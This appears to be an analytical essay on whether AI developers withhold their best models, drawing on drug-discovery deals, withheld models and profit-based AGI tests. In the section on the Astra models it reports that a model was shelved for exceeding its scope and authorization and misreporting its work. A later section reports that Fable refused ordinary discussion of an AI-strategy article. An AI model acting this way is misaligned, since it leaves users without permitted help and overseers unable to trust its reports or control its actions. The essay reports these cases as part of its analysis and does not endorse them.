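In July, Friar again told businesses to think about outcomes, this time to judge whether AI was worth its price. She argued that they should compare the value of the work AI completes with the cost of producing it, rather than simply buy the cheapest model. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI benefits if customers think this way, because its models are among the most expensive. A company can use this argument to defend high prices without claiming any rights in its customers' discoveries.

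OpenAI announced on 20 October that it had bought Orchestra Bio, which makes software for coordinating drug development. If a manufacturing batch fails, for example, Orchestra's AI agents can work out which trials the failure will delay and help managers compare their options (The Tribune, *OpenAI acquires drug development platform Orchestra Bio, expands life sciences push*). OpenAI didn't disclose the price (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). It is adding the software to Rosalind, its collection of AI models and tools for life scientists.

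Buying Orchestra gives OpenAI a better product to sell to drug companies, not a drug of its own. It also suggests that OpenAI agrees with Albergotti that much of the delay comes after the discovery of a promising molecule. Neither this purchase nor the Novo Nordisk partnership shows that OpenAI has begun to collect royalties.

The rules for such deals are still unsettled. In November, the law firm Jones Day wrote in *AI Meets The Lab* (2026) that AI companies' move into drug discovery raised critical questions about who owns the resulting intellectual property, and that traditional partnership contracts weren't designed to answer them. Some deals may also include unannounced royalties.

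Miles Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, left to use AI to find drugs instead of helping OpenAI sell it. In July, he was in talks to raise $200 million for a start-up valued at $2 billion, which had no name or product, according to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*. His choice is weak evidence about OpenAI's technology. He presumably knew more than most people about what the company's models could do, but he would also have known how readily investors were funding start-ups like his.

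### A specialised system that its owner keeps

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. The company built on AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code the same year.

DeepMind and Isomorphic were less open with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs. When they described it in *Nature* in May 2024, they didn't release the code. Scientists could use the system only through a website that restricted what they could predict, and many complained that they couldn't check or build on the work. DeepMind released the code that November, but only for non-commercial use, and academics had to apply for the trained model.

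Isomorphic has since built a proprietary system called IsoDDE. It estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which molecules to make and test, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic uses IsoDDE for its own work on cancer and immune diseases and for joint projects with drug companies.

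Alphabet's companies therefore became more secretive as their systems became more useful for designing drugs. Isomorphic keeps its best system, IsoDDE, to itself, uses it to invent things and earns money from the inventions, which is how many people expect the owner of transformative AI to behave. But IsoDDE is a specialised drug-design tool, so a company can behave this way without having a general system.

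The owner of a specialised AI system may be more likely to keep it than sell it, because almost all the potential buyers of a drug-design system, for example, are competing drug companies. Secrecy about a valuable AI may therefore be a sign of a specialised system more often than a general one, as it was with Renaissance's trading software.

Isomorphic also shares in the results of its partners' projects. In 2024 it signed contracts with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis. Inc. Russia reports that these provided $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion in milestone payments, with possible royalties on later sales. Excluding royalties, more than 97% of the potential money depends on the drugs making progress.

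Lilly and Novartis accepted the kind of terms that Albergotti expects OpenAI's customers to reject. One likely reason is that Isomorphic's scientists help design the drugs, whereas OpenAI would mostly supply a tool for the customer's scientists. They can therefore plausibly claim to be inventors, while a tool supplier would have to negotiate for any rights. Smaller companies that discover molecules for larger ones, including many that don't use AI, have long accepted similar payments.

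| Arrangement | What the AI company earns | Who pays for clinical trials | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling tools | Fees, even if the drug fails | The drug company | OpenAI's Rosalind |
| Giving access in return for royalties | A share of sales, if the drug succeeds | The drug company | Altman's suggestion of February 2026 |
| Designing drugs with a partner | An initial payment, then milestones and possibly royalties | Mainly the partner | Isomorphic with Lilly and Novartis |
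| Developing its own drugs | Most or all of the profit, if the drug succeeds | The AI company | Isomorphic's cancer research |

Isomorphic can keep more of the profit from its own drugs, but it has to pay for the trials and bear the losses when drugs fail. It raised $5 billion in November 2026, partly to prepare for trials. This brought its total to at least $7.7 billion, although it had never disclosed a drug in clinical trials, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. Its announcement reported positive results from laboratory research that comes before human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Investors expect a lot from IsoDDE, but nobody can say whether Isomorphic's drugs work better than other drugs until they reach patients.

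### Anthropic's own drugs

In April 2026 Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million, according to Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. The start-up had fewer than ten employees, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*, so Anthropic paid more than $40 million per person. The employees, who were experts in designing proteins and modelling biological molecules, joined the Anthropic group that makes tools for the biotechnology industry. Anthropic would have had less reason to pay so much for them if Claude could already do their work. But it may also have wanted the start-up's software, so the purchase is only modest evidence that Claude couldn't replace them.

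Anthropic announced at the end of June that it would also develop drugs itself. It planned to start with a few early-stage projects on neglected diseases, for which treatments are less profitable. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in WTOP's *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) that the company wanted to advance science and reduce disease, and that it needed to do this work itself to build good tools for the industry.

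Anthropic's plan to develop its own drugs is internal use, but not the kind people predict for transformative AI. The commenter dragonwriter expected the owner of such an AI to start where a small investment would earn the most, whereas Anthropic chose diseases that other companies avoid because treating them earns little. The choice may also protect Anthropic's software sales. Finance.ua's *Anthropic планує створювати власні ліки*, citing The Verge, notes that Anthropic will now sell software to drug makers that could become its competitors. Those customers have less to fear if Anthropic works on diseases they weren't going to treat.

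In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. Mithril was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, and these became Anthropic's first drug projects. Tranbarger used Claude to organise contracts, logistics and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. According to NDTV's *A One-Person Startup Just Got Bought By Anthropic*, Anthropic thinks a drug could be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest.

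The results in mice are preliminary. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers assigned the treatment by litter, not at random. They also tested the treated mice at least 126 days after the others and moved the colony in between. Differences between the litters or their living conditions could therefore explain part of the result. Other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the work.

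Mithril is more informative about which jobs AI can take over. In one week that the team chose as an example, Claude summarised a 341-page report on 113 antibody designs in under eight minutes. The team also examined six mistakes Claude had made, at least three of which had reached the outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. Two of these, which concerned production data, went unnoticed for more than four days. Claude did much of the administrative work that would normally need more employees, but Tranbarger still needed part-time scientific consultants. The laboratories still had to make the antibodies and test them on cells and mice. So Claude replaced some of the complementary assets that a drug company needs, and Tranbarger hired the others from outside.

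Anthropic has also worked with six other drug developers. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for one of them, Divergence Labs, in roughly a month, and early tests found a handful of promising ones. At another, Enveda, Claude cut the review of a set of manufacturing records from almost 26 hours to just under three, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs*. These examples are useful advertising for Claude, and Anthropic chose which ones to publicise.

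Unlike IsoDDE, Claude is a general model that Anthropic sells to the public. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that Claude can design proteins that attach to a chosen target at least as well as leading human experts can. If that is right, a general model can now do some of the work that drug companies once needed specialists or specialised software to do. Anthropic published the result and still sells the model, perhaps because drug companies are only a small part of its market.

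### The enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence mechanism that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mills notes that some scientists thought the claims were overblown.

A new gene-editing tool could be very valuable, and universities have fought for years over the patents on CRISPR. Under American law, nobody can patent an enzyme as it exists in nature, but an inventor may be able to patent a modified version or a new way of using it. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so public records may not show until about March 2028 whether anyone applied for a patent in September 2026.

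The announcement doesn't show that Anthropic gave up its commercial rights either. In many countries an inventor who publishes an invention can no longer patent it, so a company that wants a patent will usually apply before announcing the discovery. A company that only wanted publicity might make the same announcement without applying. If other scientists confirm how much Claude contributed, the discovery could show that Claude is useful in biology, but not how Anthropic plans to make money from it.

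### Giving away mathematics

OpenAI has also given discoveries away. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it hadn't released. Someone who expects the owner of an inventive AI to hoard its discoveries might take this as a sign that the results weren't worth much.

The manuscripts probably weren't worth much to OpenAI as products. Nobody can patent a theorem, and few customers would pay to see a proof. A theorem may eventually be very useful to engineers or other mathematicians, but its discoverer has no practical way to charge them for it. OpenAI therefore lost little by publishing the manuscripts, whether or not the model that produced them was transformative.

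Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Mahajan and Trefethen note that researchers in parts of mathematics can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data, whereas progress in biology often depends on new observations. An AI can therefore finish a proof with very little outside help, which it can't do when developing a drug. This helps explain why an AI company might have hundreds of mathematical results to give away but no medicines to sell. In trading and software, an AI can also do much of the work on a computer, but the results can earn money.

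OpenAI may hope that publishing will improve its reputation. Mills writes that AI companies want to claim credit for achievements such as curing cancer or solving mathematics. Such achievements can attract customers, researchers and investors, and OpenAI still plans to list its shares. Publishing also lets the company demonstrate a model without giving competitors the access they would need to distil it.

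A correct proof gives outsiders better evidence of an AI system's ability than a royalty deal does, because mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the company. But it is mainly evidence of mathematical ability, and checking 722 manuscripts takes a long time. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and it would have had good reason to leave out any that made AI cheaper to train.

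## What does it show when a developer keeps its best model to itself?

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model that it hadn't released. How much an unreleased model shows depends on why the developer held it back and what the developer did with it in the meantime. Every model spends some time inside the company before customers get it, so holding one back doesn't by itself show that the company has something too valuable to share, even if nobody would sell transformative AI. OpenAI says it spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, and it then sold the model to anyone who would pay.

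| Model | What the developer withheld | Who could use it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | The full-sized version | OpenAI and some research partners | About nine months |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | The whole model | Anthropic, then nearly 50 organisations, later about 200 | Over three months, until Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Its strongest cybersecurity functions | Users whom OpenAI had approved | Since its release in September |
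| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | The whole model | OpenAI | OpenAI never released it, but released a successor within two months |
| Safe Superintelligence's models | Everything | The company, and perhaps a few testers | Since the company's founding in 2024 |

GPT-2 could write a few fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the worry reasonable at the time, since OpenAI didn't know what would happen once text was so easy to generate, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The delay was not a sign of transformative AI. A developer knows least about a model's dangers when the model is new,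 so a cautious company may hold back a model that isn't very powerful.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never done this for an earlier model. When it announced Mythos in April, it offered it only to selected organisations. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explained that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use this ability as easily as defenders, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

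Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first partners. There were nearly 50 in all, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the newcomers included Samsung and NATO.

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but gave early access to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI models themselves. That would be an odd choice if Anthropic's main aim was to protect a commercial lead. It is somewhat less odd because Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic and the partners were supposed to use the model to secure software, but fear of rivals is still a poor explanation for withholding the model.

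Cost is a better rival explanation. Shortly before the announcement, a mistake in the software behind Anthropic's website exposed a draft in which the company called Mythos very expensive to run and said it was working to make the model more efficient before any general release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford concluded that cost was also delaying the release. Mowshowitz, in *AI #162*, thought this plausible but pointed out that a company with an expensive model can charge a high price and see who pays. Anthropic was short of computing power. It had just told subscribers that they would use up their session limits faster at busy times of day.

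Anthropic's later releases help to show whether it restricted the model because of danger or cost. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block or weaken its help with risky requests. By November Fable had reached version 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a customer sends to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million that the model produces. OpenAI charges the same for its flagship, which anyone can buy, yet Anthropic still sells Mythos only to cybersecurity teams and life scientists that it has vetted. Cost may well have delayed the first release, but it doesn't explain why the restriction continued after the price fell to an ordinary level.

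The restriction is also narrow, mostly covering help with hacking and biology. On a test of computer-based scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public can buy nearly all of the model's scientific ability.

The US government has kept Mythos from customers too. Anthropic once withdrew Mythos 5, apologised for the disruption and said it was trying to restore access. It did so for a set of American organisations once the government had given its approval and lifted export controls. Anthropic had wanted to sell the model but couldn't, though an outsider who knew only that it had stopped supplying its best model might have thought that the moment dragonwriter predicted had come.

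Some people suspect that developers call their models dangerous for publicity. The claim makes a model sound powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But exaggeration works only until customers can try the model. When Fable 5 came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it was the best model available to the public and could help him with work that hadn't been worth bringing to earlier models. He is only one user, but he had no need to flatter Anthropic, and his account suggests that the company hadn't been hiding a mediocre model. A developer that planned to use a system alone and in secret would also have little reason to announce it, and the Omegas in Tegmark's story never announced Prometheus.

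Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws that Mythos found. But breaking into other people's computers is a crime. Apart from collecting the rewards that software companies pay for reporting flaws, the main lawful way to earn money from this ability is to sell it to people who want to protect their own systems. Mythos Preview was therefore a poor test of whether a developer would rather use a valuable system than sell it, because Anthropic could hardly use the model's special ability alone.

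Anthropic used its own judgement in withholding Mythos, which makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. The system card states that Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the decision, and that the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would probably have stayed low even with a general release. Mowshowitz describes the policy as a "trust me" document.

### The Astra models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but restricted its strongest cybersecurity functions. Outside organisations can apply for such functions through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong. Much like Anthropic with Fable and Mythos, OpenAI was selling a general model widely while limiting one dangerous use of it.

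Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but dropped the plan after internal tests found problems with safety and alignment. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

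Those faults would make a model less useful to its owner as well as to customers. A system that exceeds its instructions is dangerous on the developer's trading desk, and a researcher who can't trust the system's account of an experiment has to repeat the experiment. If OpenAI's explanation is true, its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that the model was worth less than the company had hoped.

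A company that wanted to keep an exceptional model to itself could also use safety as an excuse. Nobody outside OpenAI has published tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI is the only source for its faults. But two other facts fit the official explanation better than this suspicion.

OpenAI also limited its own use of its models. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says that in September the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting the models off from the internet. A company withholding its AI to exploit it privately would want to run it as much as possible.

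The other is OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of complex professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was the first public model that OpenAI had rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Many people expect this to be the first ability that a developer would refuse to share, because it helps competitors catch up. OpenAI included it in an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, though the company may have a better model that it hasn't released.

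Developers also increasingly have legal reasons to hold models back. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed AI models without the necessary safeguards (Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*). A company facing such lawsuits will be more willing to withhold a model it has doubts about, regardless of how capable the model is.

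### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to what people expect of an owner of transformative AI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with others in June 2024. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company has said it will release no products until it has developed superintelligence, an AI that can outperform experts in nearly every field. When investors valued SSI at $30 billion, it had about 20 employees. Job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering the office.

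In August 2026 SSI seemed about to change course. One of its investors, Gavin Baker, said it would launch its first language model within days, and other investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product (Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). Unnamed experts claimed the new model could keep learning as it read. But in October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its aim of "one goal and one product" and mentioned no launch.

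SSI has enough money and few enough staff to go years without selling anything, whether its research is going well or badly. Singh cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion in total funding, and Globes reports a staff of just over 50. Anthropic employs about a hundred times as many people and has far larger computing bills.

Many companies are in a similar position. The Economist counted 29 new AI laboratories founded over two years, of which fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, so at least 19 had nothing on sale. If none of these companies has transformative AI, and a company that did have it would never sell, the likelihood ratio for selling nothing is at most 1 divided by 0.65, or about 1.5. Selling nothing would then raise a 10% chance that a company has transformative AI to only about 15%. Even 10% would be a high starting estimate for a company that has shown the public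 nothing.

SSI has never sold anything, so its refusal to sell also provides little new information. A launch would be more informative. SSI has promised to sell once it has superintelligence, so selling, rather than continuing to withhold, would amount to a claim that it had succeeded. But SSI is under pressure from investors, so a launch could equally mean that it had given up waiting.

### How far behind are public models?

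*Model access for third-parties* argues that the models outsiders can use will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months. According to the post, written in late June 2026, outsiders could not buy the most powerful models at any price at that time. Fable 5 had been available only briefly by then, and some commenters on the post had used it for just a few days.

Gaps of this length have happened before. GPT-4's gap of six months is at the top of the range, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos for about three and a half months before the public first got Fable. But the same gap matters more when AI is improving faster. The post illustrates this with figures for how many times faster software research would go with AI than without it. The figures come from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance.

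| Date | With the best internal model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In the first row, insiders work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders whose model is three months older. In the last row, with the same delay, they work about 20 times as fast. These are forecasts of a very rapid takeoff, and according to the post they probably exaggerate the difference in speed, because AI speeds up most outsiders' work less than it speeds up software work. But even in a slower takeoff, someone who looked only at the length of the delay could miss a large change in the advantage it gives insiders.

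The post attributes a growing gap mostly to politics. It predicts that the US government will make releases slower and harder because of security and competition with other countries. According to the post, it is also more likely than not that AI systems better than human researchers will not go on general sale before their developers achieve superintelligence. If officials rather than owners caused the delay, it would be little evidence of whether a developer preferred to keep its AI.

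One commenter was very surprised by the suggestion that Mythos-level models might be the last that developers sold widely, and asked how AI companies would keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better ones. The person who replied put the chance at perhaps 10%, and suggested that developers could keep improving and selling Mythos-class models while more businesses adopted them. They could also demonstrate better models privately to investors, get money from the government or find other sources of income.

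Events so far support the commenter's view. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling newer models to the public. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Google's new model Neon was only one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2 on a widely used index of AI capability. A company that had stopped at the Mythos generation would have fallen behind within months. The reply's alternatives are more realistic for a developer with a long lead or government funding.

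### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people about AI that could do AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, well before Mythos. Seven of the people worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and most of the others were academics.

When the interviewers asked what companies would do with such a system, 20 people gave a clear answer. Half expected companies to keep it internal, a fifth expected them to release it, and the rest said it would depend on the company or on governments. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 people expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The authors don't explain the difference. They also used Claude to sort the answers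 into categories. The interviews are more useful as a source of arguments than as a poll, especially because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a company wouldn't want to help its competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Scarce computing came up in ten. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. That tenfold return would beat the almost sevenfold revenue Anthropic gets from serving paying customers. But his figure was a guess about a future system, and saving on salaries isn't the same as earning money from customers.

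On the other side, the labs' need for money came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said that researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing. A researcher at a leading company made the case for complementary assets. He or she thought that labs know so little about any field except AI that they would do better to trade with the rest of the world than to automate it themselves.

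Two participants said, before the interviewers asked about secrecy, that companies deciding to keep models internal for a competitive advantage in research would be a key milestone. One interviewee, a forecaster, said that a lot of internal-only use of very advanced systems would point to a fast takeoff. This was a minority view, whereas better coding, including the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone, came up as a milestone in eight conversations.

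The milestone has a practical weakness, because outsiders learn that a model was withheld only if the company announces it or fails to hide it. Mythos became famous within weeks. If a company kept a model for research and never mentioned it, outsiders would see no sign of it until something leaked or the company's products improved unusually fast. The known cases therefore over-represent companies that had a reason to disclose what they were withholding.

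### How much research do developers hand to AI?

How a developer uses AI internally may be a better signal than what it refuses to sell. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggests looking at how much authority companies give their systems. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises an interview in which she says executives like to boast about how much of their code AI writes. She would rather know what share of a company's software changes AI both wrote and reviewed, with little human involvement in either step. She also wants to know how many higher-level decisions companies leave to AI in practice.

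This is a sensible test because a company suffers if it trusts an AI too much. A company that lets an AI approve its own code changes is risking its product on the AI's judgement, whereas one whose engineers check every change is only using the AI to write code faster. A royalty deal without an up-front fee is useful evidence for the same reason.

Anthropic has published more about this than most developers. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its software in May, and the figure has since passed 90%. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The September figure is closer to what Cotra asks for, since leading work involves making decisions. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

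Anthropic has also said that it hasn't found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress, even though Claude writes almost all the code. Both can be true because writing code is only part of research. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and an AI starts to do all of it instantly, a project that took 100 days now takes 70, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. To double the speed, the AI would have to halve the project's total time, which also includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them.

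The Mythos Preview system card contains an earlier judgement on the same point. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and in April the company concluded that Mythos hadn't crossed it. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. The company was less confident that Mythos was below the threshold than it had been about any previous model.

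Staff nonetheless used Mythos broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than its predecessors had, according to a passage reproduced in *claude mythos preview system card*. Anthropic attributed this to the model's reliability, but admitted that its rare failures could be quite concerning. By Cotra's standard, this use is more informative than the decision to keep Mythos from the public, because it shows what people who knew the model were willing to let it do.

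Several commenters on *Model access for third-parties* said that Fable 5 had blocked requests about AI research. One of them knew of programmes that offered security teams fuller access for cyber work, but of nothing similar for AI research. This restriction fits the original argument unusually well, because a developer that had entered an industry itself might refuse customers there first, and Anthropic is certainly in AI research.

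However, automated research is also a danger that Anthropic's safety policy covers, so a company that cared only about safety might block the same requests. The filters were also too imprecise to reveal much about Anthropic's motives. A researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, found that Fable refused even to discuss an article on AI strategy, and nobody in the thread could tell which filter was responsible. Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it refused AI research requests from a competitor that it trusted on security. It gave Google access to Mythos for cyber defence, but nothing suggests that it would give Google an unrestricted Mythos to build the next Gemini.

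### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence about internal use comes from the developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the models' internal deployment and on AI self-improvement, but OpenAI published the card on the day it released the models. Outsiders can learn from such a report how a company used a model before releasing it, but not whether the company has another model that it doesn't plan to release.

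Cotra worries about this delay. Companies usually publish test scores when they launch a product, so a company that was far ahead could keep its best model secret while releasing products only slightly better than its competitors'. She proposes that developers report their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have anything to sell.

OpenAI has disclosed some of its progress by publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. If perplexity fell sharply and no public model improved as much, outsiders would have some reason to think OpenAI was keeping a much stronger model to itself. They would have to trust OpenAI's measurements, though, and better prediction doesn't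 translate directly into better inventions or higher profits.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public. According to the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions before release, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get versions with as few safeguards as possible. But evaluators depend on developers' cooperation and may have to keep quiet. A METR employee guessed that if a developer refused METR the access it needed, METR would normally wait until the model was released to say so publicly. He thought METR would tell the government if the refusal left it unable to rule out an imminent catastrophe.

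California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the catastrophic risks of using them internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries cover risk rather than productivity or profit, and the state's public records law doesn't give the public a right to see them. The duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a company that had built a powerful system and sold nothing, as SSI hopes to do, could fall outside it.

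Cotra considered a confidential system of this kind for her proposed measures, and she doubts it would work well. A small agency without enough technical staff might read the evidence too slowly, and the public might not believe its warnings. Developers could instead send their figures to an independent body that published only an industry average. But she says there are so few leading developers that people could probably guess which figures belonged to whom.

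## Is the ability to make money a test of general capability?

Outsiders can't easily check how a developer uses its models internally, but they can often find out whether the developer makes money. Earnings also look harder to fake than a test score, because customers have to pay. Several people have therefore proposed earnings as a test of what an AI can do, and Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wrote such a test into a contract.

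### The AGI provision in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its computing costs, but the deal would exclude AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs a way to tell when AGI has arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition vague enough that it could lead to long legal disputes.

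In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete definition of AGI from documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Under the reported wording, OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate $100 billion in total profit, but they did not have to have earned it already. Commentators often shorten this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", but the words "only when" make the ability to generate that profit a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The amount came from the cap on investors' returns and was not an estimate of what AGI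 would be worth.

In October 2025 the companies revised the agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Several terms depended on the panel's verdict, and the companies replaced those terms six months later.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
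| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is ending it, except where Microsoft needs the methods to sell the models |

Under the October terms, the confidential research included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. If the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could have withheld those models from its closest partner, much as people expect the owner of transformative AI to do.

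Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI disclosed whether the $100 billion was still part of the definition. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said only that the contract's definition and the process for applying it hadn't changed.

Microsoft's April announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It commits OpenAI to payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* has the same wording. Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI provision had ended. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies had scrapped it, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who said Microsoft had exchanged exclusivity for certainty. The companies' own statements establish that the payments no longer depend on AGI and that the licence has a fixed end date, but the companies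 don't explicitly say that the provision has ended.

OpenAI gave up something valuable when it agreed to this, because satisfying the panel by 2027 would have let it stop paying Microsoft three years sooner. In return, it gained the right to sell through other cloud companies, including Amazon, with which it had a $50 billion arrangement. It might have accepted that exchange whether it thought AGI was close or far away.

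### Suleyman's test and Mann's test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, proposed a smaller test in MIT Technology Review in July 2023. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and asks it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find a promising product, get a manufacturer to make it, negotiate contracts, arrange delivery and run the advertising. People could approve some steps, such as opening a bank account. Suleyman called an AI that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage he placed before AGI.

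The test requires more varied skills than trading does, so a specialised system would be less likely to pass it. But a tenfold return also takes luck. If one online shop in 100 made that return by luck, a company could quietly launch 200 shops, expect two to succeed, and announce only those two.

The test also gets harder as more people use the same AI, because they compete away the profits it could earn them (rent dissipation). An AI might pass the test in its first month on sale and fail it a year later without becoming any less capable.

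Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test based on hiring. According to *Economic Turing Test*, a summary of his views, an employer contracts an agent to do a job for one to three months and learns only afterwards whether it was a person or a machine. If the employer was happy to hire the machine, it passes for that job. Mann would consider AI transformative once machines could pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay.

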